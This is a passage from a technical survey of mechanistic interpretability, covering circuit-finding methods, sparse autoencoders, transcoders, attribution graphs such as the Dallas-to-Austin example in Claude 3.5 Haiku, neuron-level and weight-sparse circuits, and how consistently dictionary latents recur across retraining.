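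The newest methods learn a ranking of components directly. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) does this and evaluates the results with MIB. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that the Matryoshka circuits overshoot on the IOI task, which raises their CPR score. Their method, JuntaLearner, patches sets of attention heads together and learns which sets have the largest effect. It starts with large sets, to detect heads that matter only in combination, and gradually shrinks the sets. It can also hold later heads at their original values so that they cannot compensate for the patched ones. In the IOI circuit, ordinary patching gave the backup name movers a larger effect (0.74) than the name movers (0.14). Holding later heads fixed reversed the order, with 0.60 for the backup name movers and 1.16 for the name movers.

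Vaidyanathan and colleagues added two measures of removal. "Kill" is the performance lost by patching the circuit, as a fraction of the performance lost by patching every candidate component. "Net" subtracts the average damage to other tasks, since a head that many tasks need would otherwise look like part of each task's circuit. On MIB's public test data, one untuned run of JuntaLearner beat the published Matryoshka circuits on kill, net and CMD. The advantage on kill is partly due to JuntaLearner's training, which usually maximises the effect of removal. The better CMD is stronger evidence, because the method did not train for it.

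A method can score highly and still miss part of the circuit. On planted circuits, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that missing edges account for about three quarters of the errors of EAP and EAP-IG. Good methods can also disagree. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared the top 200 edges from two attribution methods on ten tasks in two models, with 7 and 12 billion parameters. The average overlap (IoU) was 42%, far above the 6% or less expected by chance, but this still means that more than half of the edges in the two circuits combined appeared in only one of them.

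## Tracing circuits between learned features

A circuit made of attention heads, like the one for the IOI task, does not show what information the heads pass on. A circuit whose nodes are features instead of components would show this. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, possibly because of superposition, so most researchers who want such a circuit first train a second network to find better units.

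### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An encoder *E* gives every dictionary entry a score, a ReLU removes the negative scores, and a decoder *D* rebuilds the vector:

*z* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*

Here *x* is the activation, *x̂* is its reconstruction, and *b* and *c* are learned offsets. Each entry of *z* is a latent, or candidate feature, and the matching column of *D* is its direction. In the simplest version, training minimises

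loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *z*i

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second pushes most latents to zero. The columns of *D* have a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink the latents and lengthen the columns to avoid the penalty.

A TopK SAE doesn't need the penalty because it keeps only the *k* largest positive scores. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied public SAEs for the small language model Pythia-70M. Each SAE keeps 16 of its 32,768 latents at each position.

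The three unit vectors from the earlier example, 120 degrees apart in a plane, form a tiny SAE if they serve as both encoder and decoder. This SAE reconstructs a single feature exactly, but when two features are present, their latents are half as large as they should be, so the reconstruction is half of the original vector. The missing half is the error, which a circuit built from latents has to account for.

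Samuel Marks and colleagues built "sparse feature circuits" from SAE latents. One of their tasks was subject-verb agreement, where a model should continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each latent affects the gap between the two verbs' logits, and kept the latents with the largest effects. They also included the SAEs' reconstruction error as a separate node if its effect was large enough.

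### Transcoders

Such a circuit shows which latents matter, but the connections between them are hard to read. A latent before an MLP layer affects a latent after it through thousands of neurons, and the nonlinear function makes the effect depend on everything else in the input. A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the MLP layer. It has the same form as an SAE but learns to predict the layer's output from its input.

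The effect of an earlier latent *s* on the score of a later latent *t*, through the residual stream, is then a simple product:

effect of *s* on *t* = *a*s × (*d*s · *e*t)

Here *a*s is the activation of *s*, *d*s is its decoder direction and *e*t is the encoder direction of *t*. Only *a*s depends on the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) introduced this method and found that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

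Many of the connections in the second factor do nothing, although it looks like a wiring diagram that holds for every input. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found large weights between latents that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens, so they concentrated on diagrams for one prompt at a time.

Their version, the cross-layer transcoder, lets a latent read from one layer and write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. The reconstruction of MLP layer *n* is

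*ŷ*n = Σ *D*m→n *a*m, summed over layers *m* = 1 to *n*

where *a*m is the vector of latents that read from layer *m*. The training loss adds up the squared errors of all layers, plus a penalty of λ tanh(*c*‖*D*i‖*a*i) for each latent *i*, where *D*i contains everything the latent writes. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty depends more on how many latents are active than on how strongly.

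### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues worked at Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, and applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. For a given prompt, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the original model and record its attention weights, its normalisation scales and the output of every MLP layer.
2. Replace each MLP layer with the transcoder's reconstruction. This gives the replacement model.
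3. Hold the attention weights and normalisation scales at their recorded values. The only nonlinear steps left are the thresholds that decide whether a latent is active.
4. At each layer and position, add back the difference between the recorded MLP output and the reconstruction. These differences are the error nodes. The result, called the local replacement model, matches the original exactly on this prompt.
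5. Draw an edge from each active latent, input token and error node to each later latent and output logit that it affects. The edge's weight is the source's activation times the sum of all linear routes to the target, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.
6. Prune the graph, then group latents with similar roles by hand.

The edges into a latent add up to its score before the threshold, so each edge accounts for a definite share of that score. Error nodes have no incoming edges, because nothing in the graph explains the errors.

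To prune, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If *A* is the resulting matrix, the influence of one node on another over paths of every length is

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

Suppose a logit receives an edge of 3 from latent P and an edge of −1 from latent Q. Their absolute values, scaled to sum to 1, are 3/4 and 1/4. If half of P's input comes from an error node and all other input to P and Q comes from the prompt's tokens, the error node has an influence of 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 on the logit and the tokens have 5/8. By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500.

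### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". It could reach this answer in two steps, by way of Texas, or it could have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin. The attribution graph contains both routes:

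```
Dallas ────→ Texas ──────────┐
   │                         │
   └───── (shortcut) ────────┼──→ say Austin ──→ "Austin"
                             │
capital ───→ say a capital ──┘
```

Each label stands for a group of latents. The "Texas" group, for instance, contains latents that are active on various texts about Texas, and the "say Austin" group raises the logit of "Austin".

To test the diagram, the researchers set one group at a time in the original model to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing "Dallas" reduced "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" reduced "say a capital" but not "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model's answer was no longer a capital.

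In the most informative test, the researchers swapped one state's latents for another's. A second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, gave a similar graph in which a group of "California" latents took the place of the "Texas" ones. The researchers then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" latents and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A stored association between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer, so later parts of the model must be able to use the state these latents represent to find its capital.

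This swap is close to an interchange intervention on a variable for the state, except that the experimenters chose the strength of the edit. Some swaps needed a stronger edit, particularly when the replacement was not a US state. The swap shows that the two-step route exists and can determine the answer, but it does not measure how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut.

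### What the graph shows about the original model

The error nodes force the local replacement model to match the original model's output on its own prompt, so this agreement is no evidence that the graph is right. Without the error nodes or the frozen attention, the best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest cases by using only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence.

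The transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with 88 active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, with 235 active, and an error of 21.7%. This error matters more on some prompts than on others. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

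Interventions in the original model are better evidence, but some of their results are guaranteed in advance. When Ameisen and colleagues edit a latent, they fix the outputs of all MLP layers up to a chosen layer and freeze the attention weights. Within that range, the direct effect of "Dallas" latents on "Texas" latents follows from the same fixed weights that produced the edge, so it must agree with the graph. The intervention tests the graph by showing whether the effects continue as predicted after that layer and reach the output. Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the model's output as the most important validation, and the answer "Sacramento" is evidence of this kind.

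Ameisen and colleagues also tested the predictions more systematically in the 18-layer model. Over 20 prompts, the graph's measure of one latent's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second latent of removing the first. They then applied the same perturbations to the local replacement model and the original, and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over further layers.

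An arithmetic example shows how rough the agreement can be. For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the latents for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the last digits had been 9 and 9. Suppressing the latents for the final 9 should then have given 92, as if the last digits had been 6 and 6, but the model answered 91.

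Frozen attention leaves out part of the mechanism. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't explain why an attention head attended to that token, which is the interesting part because the head has to match the two occurrences of "Aunt". The graph also shows only active latents, so it misses cases where the answer depends on one latent keeping another inactive. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and describe their published examples as successes that capture only a small part of the model's mechanisms.

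### Shortcuts that the replacement invents

A more serious problem is that a cross-layer transcoder can reproduce every activation and still compute them differently. Suppose a network has two layers and three inputs that are 0 or 1:

first layer: *a* = ReLU(*x*1 + *x*2 − 1)

second layer: *b* = ReLU(*a* + *x*3 − 1)

The final value *b* is 1 only if all three inputs are 1. A cross-layer transcoder could have one latent for *a* and another in the first layer that computes ReLU(*x*1 + *x*2 + *x*3 − 2) and writes the result directly into the second layer's output. The transcoder would reproduce both layers' outputs exactly. But if an experimenter sets *a* to 0 when all the inputs are 1, *b* becomes 0 in the network and stays at 1 in the transcoder.

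*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this failure in a toy model of Boolean logic, where a cross-layer transcoder turned a multi-step circuit into a sum of one-step circuits. The usual sparsity penalties can encourage this. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes yield very different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models.

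Ameisen and colleagues had noticed something similar on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Single-layer transcoders gave a path through seven "Copenhagen" latents in successive layers, and cross-layer transcoders merged these into latents in the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but the longer one also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents reinforcing each other. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph omits a real step. In the Dallas case, the swap supports an intermediate Texas step, so the main risk is that the graph has compressed other steps around it.

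The rule that selects active latents can also make latents change sharply when the model's activation barely changes. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps two latents, and the three highest scores are 5, 3 and 2.9. If an edit lowers the second score to 2.8, that latent drops from 3 to 0 and the third jumps from 0 to 2.9, although the model's activation has hardly moved. Li found that removing one latent changed the selection at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, across five pairs of public SAEs. Researchers normally build attribution graphs assuming that the selection stays the same.

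Li's correction adds the predicted change to every score and then selects latents again. In one pair of SAEs, this reduced the median error in the predicted latents from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change gives an error of 1. But when Li wrote the corrected latents back into the model, they predicted its choice of verb less accurately than the uncorrected ones, because the latents that entered or left the selection represented a larger change than the model made. A graph that predicts the dictionary's behaviour more accurately can therefore be worse at predicting the model's.

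### Using the model's own neurons

One way to avoid these problems is to trace circuits through neurons, which belong to the original model and leave no reconstruction error. Researchers had largely given up on neurons because the circuits seemed too large. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons were wrong to use the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, where the axes have no special meaning. They instead used the hidden activations inside the layer, where the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

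They closed the remaining gap with a better method for scoring neurons, called RelP. Like attribution patching, RelP multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by a gradient, but it computes the gradient while freezing attention weights, normalisation scales and part of each neuron's nonlinear function. They used this simplified model only for scoring and ran all the tests on the original.

In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 MLP neurons were enough for the subject-verb agreement tasks. Replacing all other MLP neurons with their average values preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, while replacing only those 200 removed nearly all of it. This is good evidence that the 200 neurons are both sufficient and necessary, although only for simple sentences. SAE circuits of similar size performed no better.

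Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed "Texas", for example, the model named the capitals of other states. Steering just one "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 such questions.

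The same two steps appear in a different model described with different units, which is encouraging. The match between the groups is weaker evidence, because the researchers already knew which six categories to look for and left out most of the 257 neurons. The experiment also does not settle which units are easier to understand. Ameisen and colleagues had found their latents clearly more interpretable than neurons, but Arora and colleagues object that this comparison only discarded weakly active neurons and did not apply the full tracing method to neurons.

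*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses the same scores to find a circuit of 18 neurons in Pythia-1b. All 18 were among the top 35 neurons under both RelP and integrated gradients. Two variants of RelP agreed on 42 of the top 50 neurons but on only 356 of the top 1,024, so the choice of method matters more for the many neurons with small effects. Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, reports that several groups have applied transcoder graphs to open models such as Gemma 2 2B and reproduced many of the original findings.

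### Training models with few connections

Another option is to train a model whose own circuits are small. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then learned which neurons and channels to keep while fixing the rest at their average values.

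The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall performance. The smallest can be described completely. One, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A neuron in the first MLP layer is positive on either kind of opening mark, and a second is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, whose sign determines the closing mark.

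Gao and colleagues tested whether their circuits were both sufficient and necessary for their tasks. The circuits do the tasks with everything else fixed at its average, and the model does badly when only the circuit's nodes are ablated. Their best evidence is a prediction about new inputs. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, one model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, so the model should fail on long nested lists. It failed on them even without pruning, and dense models of similar ability failed too.

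*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in weight-sparse models have an interpretable role, far more than in dense models. But sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the best dense ones. They have preliminary results from training a sparse model to imitate a dense one layer by layer, but, as with other replacement models, the sparse model may work differently from the one it imitates.

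Even in a sparse model, the pruned circuit may not be what the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. Drori then pruned a sparse model to do a nonsense task, writing "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The resulting circuit of about 30 nodes was over 95% accurate, while the real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes. In other circuits, some nodes had a different meaning after pruning than in the full model.

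The most worrying result came from sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The two names in the pruning data always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun either by matching Leo's gender or by taking the opposite of Mia's. Drori ran the pruning 100 times on one model with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target accuracy. Many of these produced circuits that used only the second rule, which gives the wrong answer when both names have the same gender. The full model averaged 81% on same-gender sentences, so it could not have been relying on that rule.

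Drori's results show that a small, readable circuit can perform a task well and still be the wrong explanation. They don't refute the quotation-mark circuit, because Drori set removed activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Zeros gave smaller circuits, but Drori thinks in hindsight that averages might have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues also checked the quotation-mark circuit by hand with activation patching.

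### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

Parameter decomposition, which researchers have developed since 2025, starts from an ordinary trained model and splits its weights instead of its activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices,

*W* = *C*1 + *C*2 + … + *C*n

and looks for a split in which only a few of the components matter on any one input. Each component is then a candidate mechanism. The sum reproduces the original weights, so there is no separate network whose computation could differ from the model's. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) takes a related approach and factorises a pretrained model's matrices into sparse ones, whose parts serve as the units of a circuit.

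It is hard to decide which components matter. Suppose three of them add 2, 5 and −5 to a logit. Removing the last two together leaves the total at 2, which suggests that they are irrelevant, but removing only one of those two changes the total to −3 or 7. In a comment on Drori's post, a developer of parameter decomposition suspects that the pruned circuits rely on cancellations like this. To prevent such cancellations in parameter decomposition, its developers began to remove random subsets of components during training, and later let an adversary choose what to remove. The adversary has to make one choice for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could use noise on particular inputs to break even a correct explanation.

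This test of sufficiency is demanding because the chosen components must produce the right output whichever of the others are present. It is a weaker test of whether only those components can produce that output. If two components are redundant, like the units *A* and *B* that each copied the same input, either one can pass the test while the other is counted as irrelevant.

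## Whether features recur when the dictionary is retrained

The nodes of a circuit between latents come from a dictionary, whose training starts from random weights. Training again on the same activations with a different seed produces a second dictionary for the same network. If latents correspond to features that the network represents, most of them should appear in both dictionaries.

### Matching latents

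Two dictionaries may contain the same latents in a different order, so a researcher first has to pair them up. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two latents' directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. A simpler method matches each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, so several latents may share a match.

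The two methods can disagree. Suppose latents A1 and A2 from the first run have cosines of 0.95 and 0.8 with B1 from the second run, and 0.2 and 0.3 with B2. Both are close to B1, but one-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1, so A2 is paired with B2, at a cosine of only 0.3. This rarely matters in practice. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) tried both methods on GPT-2 and found that the sets of matched latents had an overlap (IoU) of 0.978.

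The researcher also has to decide how high the cosine must be to count as a match. Most studies use 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. This is far above chance, since two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value. But it is not very strict, because when two directions have a cosine of 0.7, each accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length.

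Some studies avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the average cosine similarity, but this hides how much match quality varies across latents. An average of 0.6 could mean that every latent has a mediocre match, or that half have a perfect match and half have almost none.

### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same latent in the other dictionary, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, trained on the same text in the same order, shared 42% of their latents. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

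Most matched pairs were either clearly similar or clearly unrelated, which partly justifies the threshold. The share of latents without a partner fell only slowly as more runs were compared. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a Pythia dictionary still had no partner in any of the other eight dictionaries. Some of these were easy to interpret, including one that was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single dictionary can therefore miss features that another run would find.

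Earlier studies found that more than 90% of latents recurred in GPT-2, but those studies used smaller dictionaries, with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty instead of TopK. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that ReLU dictionaries overlap more than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each latent recurs. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on the layer-7 residual stream of GPT-2, and checked each latent in one dictionary against the other 95. They call a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95% of runs, and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. These are some of their results for different kinds of dictionary:

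| Dictionary | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The ReLU dictionary is the most stable and the least accurate, but a more stable dictionary is not always less accurate. The JumpReLU dictionary, which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent, explains as much variance as the last TopK dictionary and has a third as many unstable latents.

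In the main experiment, with 64 active latents, the average latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs. This is not directly comparable with the earlier 30%, because the two studies used different models, layers and dictionary sizes, and the newer one compared only decoder directions. More training did not remove the instability, as the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

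To test how much the unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set some latents to zero and put the resulting reconstruction back into GPT-2. Removing unstable latents changed the model's predictions only slightly, while removing a quarter as many stable ones did much more damage. Unstable latents are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44%, but removing four times as many more than offsets that difference.

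Unstable latents also typically detect spellings, such as words that start with "Tor", while stable ones typically detect phrases such as "so as to" or groups of related words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of automatically generated descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones.

### One plane, two sets of directions

A latent may fail to recur because the second dictionary has nothing like it, or because the second dictionary divides the same space differently. Suppose that some activations lie in a plane and cover a circle evenly. One dictionary has latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another has them at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either dictionary can express any point in the plane as a sum of at most two latents with positive coefficients. The point (1, 0) is the first dictionary's 0-degree latent, and in the second dictionary it is the sum of the latents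 at 60 and 300 degrees:

(0.5, 0.87) + (0.5, −0.87) = (1, 0)

The first dictionary is sparser for this point, but the second is sparser for others, and they do equally well over the whole circle. The closest latents across the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5. The dictionaries describe the same plane, but by the usual rule they have no latents in common.

The example also shows how much the threshold can affect the number of latents counted as shared. If each dictionary had four latents at right angles, with the second set rotated by 45 degrees, each latent's best cosine with the other set would be 0.707. All of them would count as shared at a threshold of 0.70, and none would at 0.71.

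Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Twenty of the features lay in a single plane, and these recurred about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 recurred in almost every run.

In GPT-2, the unstable latents were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones, but these were still about 60% of the available dimensions. Any two subspaces of that size would overlap a good deal, so overlap alone is weak evidence that different runs share a subspace. Better evidence is that the leading directions of the unstable latents in one run accurately approximated those in other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues say this does not prove that every unstable latent arises from a different choice of axes.

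There is independent evidence that language models use such spaces. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that days of the week, temperatures and colours lie along curves or curved surfaces in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation from the average for "Wednesday" towards that for "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly.

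A dictionary can represent such a curve with a few latents that are all active along its whole length, or with many latents that each cover one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found that trained SAEs mix the two, and they argue that researchers should look for groups of latents instead of single ones. Their method finds latents that tend to be active together or to exclude each other, and on artificial data it recovered the correct groups without labels.

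### Feature splitting

Changing the size of a dictionary also changes its latents. One latent can become several in a larger dictionary, which is called feature splitting. In one case, a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, became three latents, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and measured the reconstruction error. Some latents lowered the error, so they carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. In a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657, including one for "make sure", had no close counterpart in a smaller dictionary of 768 latents.

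Other latents in large dictionaries seemed to combine simpler features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square".

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the decomposition is rough. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of indivisible features.

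Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that splitting goes away once the dictionary is large enough. Suppose a network represents "pet", "dog" and "cat". A dictionary with one latent available for these features learns a general pet latent. With two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no latent is active for all pets. With three, it can learn all three features, and the general latent returns.

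Peng and colleagues tested this on text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a whole text, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. In the smallest dictionary for Gemini embeddings, one latent responded to at least 88% of the words starting with each of "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the closest equivalent responded to all the "ah" words but only 24% to 39% of each other group. With 131,072, one latent again responded to most words in all four groups, at least 93% of each. The drop did not occur when they allowed more active latents in the smaller dictionaries, so the limit on active latents may be the main cause of splitting.

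They also retrained three of the Gemini dictionaries with a new seed and counted decoder directions that matched at 0.7:

| Latents | Matched | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The number of matched latents here rises 38-fold as the dictionaries grow, though Paulo and Belrose took a falling percentage of matches as a sign that larger dictionaries diverge. The increase fits Peng and colleagues' view that a larger dictionary keeps the common features and adds rarer ones, which recur less reliably when it is retrained. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries also had a match in every larger dictionary.

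These results may not carry over to the activations inside a language model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B and found a far smaller core of shared latents. Two transcoders with a million latents each shared about 22,000, or roughly 2%. In most configurations, more than half of the shared latents matched the model's own neurons, which a researcher could have used without training a transcoder.

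### Dictionaries for random networks

Randomised networks are a useful control for dictionaries as well as for probes. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). A language model then described each latent and used the description to predict where it would be active. In many settings, particularly with larger models, these predictions scored similarly for random and trained networks.

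In random networks, the latents mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, whereas in trained networks they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A random network still passes on information about which token it received, and a latent that detects one token is easy to describe, so a good description of a latent is weak evidence that the network learned the feature.

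Other tests distinguish trained networks from random ones better. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, found that dictionaries for a trained Pythia-1B did better than those for a random one on most tests that use labelled concepts, though one test favoured the random network. Gerasimov and colleagues found a clear difference in recurrence. When they randomised GPT-2, the share of stable latents collapsed over a wide range of thresholds, although many latents still had convincing descriptions.

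### When a dictionary has to be unique

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) sets out a classical condition under which a sparse description is unique. The spark of a dictionary *D* is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. If the spark is greater than 2*m*, an activation has at most one description with *m* active latents. This is because if *z* and *z*′ are both such descriptions, then *D*(*z* − *z*′) = 0, and *z* − *z*′ has at most 2*m* nonzero entries. That is too few for a linear dependence, so *z* and *z*′ must be equal.

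The three latents in the plane have a spark of 3, so the condition holds when one latent is active but fails when two are. Most points on the circle need two active latents.

This condition makes the description unique once the dictionary is fixed. For the dictionary itself, the same paper cites a proof that a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and no reconstruction error has unique latents, up to their order and scale. Real SAEs leave some error, and the TopK dictionary with 64 active latents in the GPT-2 experiment left about 11% of the variance unexplained.

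Peng and colleagues proved a broader theorem. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most *K* atomic features, that the features occur in every combination, and that no 2*K* of their directions are close to linearly dependent. Then no other dictionary can describe all activations exactly with fewer active latents, and any smaller dictionary needs at least 2*K*. This is a strong result if atomic features exist, but the theorem assumes that they do. It also doesn't rule out larger dictionaries that use *K* latents at a time.

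The encoder may be part of the reason features differ between seeds. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that the usual encoder is too simple to find the best sparse description even when the dictionary is known. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the encoder with a separate calculation for each activation and reports much better agreement between seeds. *Aligned Training* (2026) also improves agreement, by tying each latent's encoder direction to its decoder direction.

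Runs can agree more without their latents getting any closer to the network's own features. In the plane, a rule that one latent must point at 0 degrees would make all runs agree without making that direction any more important in the network. Agreement can also be accidental. An earlier study used a public collection of dictionaries to match latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the DeepMind interpretability team that every dictionary in the collection had started from the same seed, so the matches probably depended on it.

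Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, attribute the differences between retrained dictionaries to the training objective, which rewards a dictionary for reconstructing one layer, regardless of what the network does next. They treat depth as time and estimate a linear operator that carries functions of the activations from one layer to the next. Under their assumptions, the operator's eigenvalues do not depend on the choice of coordinates, and the estimates converge as the data grows. But the corresponding directions predicted the effects of ablation on the indirect object identification (IOI) task less well than principal components did. They conclude that the structure that can be uniquely identified is not the same as the structure people can interpret.

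### What this means for a circuit between latents

Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations, without claiming that the model uses exactly those features. On this view, a circuit between latents is relative to its dictionary. Experiments on the original model are still informative, because editing a direction has the same effect whichever dictionary supplied it. When researchers swapped "Texas" for "California" in Claude 3.5 Haiku and got "Sacramento", the result did not depend on whether retraining the dictionary would produce the same latents. But the number of nodes in the graph could well depend on this, as could the claim that no other latents take part.

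If there is a stable core of real features, a researcher can check which nodes of a circuit belong to it, and this may not require many training runs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used six statistics from a single run to predict which latents would recur. It ranked a recurring latent above a non-recurring one about 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone. Dropping every unstable node would still be risky, because Gerasimov and colleagues measured importance over ordinary text, and a latent that hardly matters there could be essential on the prompt under study.

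If subspaces are the right units, the nodes should be groups of latents. Suppose a later latent reads the plane along the 0-degree direction, and the activation is (1, 0). The first dictionary gives one edge of weight 1, and the second gives two edges of weight 1/2 each. The graphs differ, but the plane's total effect is 1 in both.

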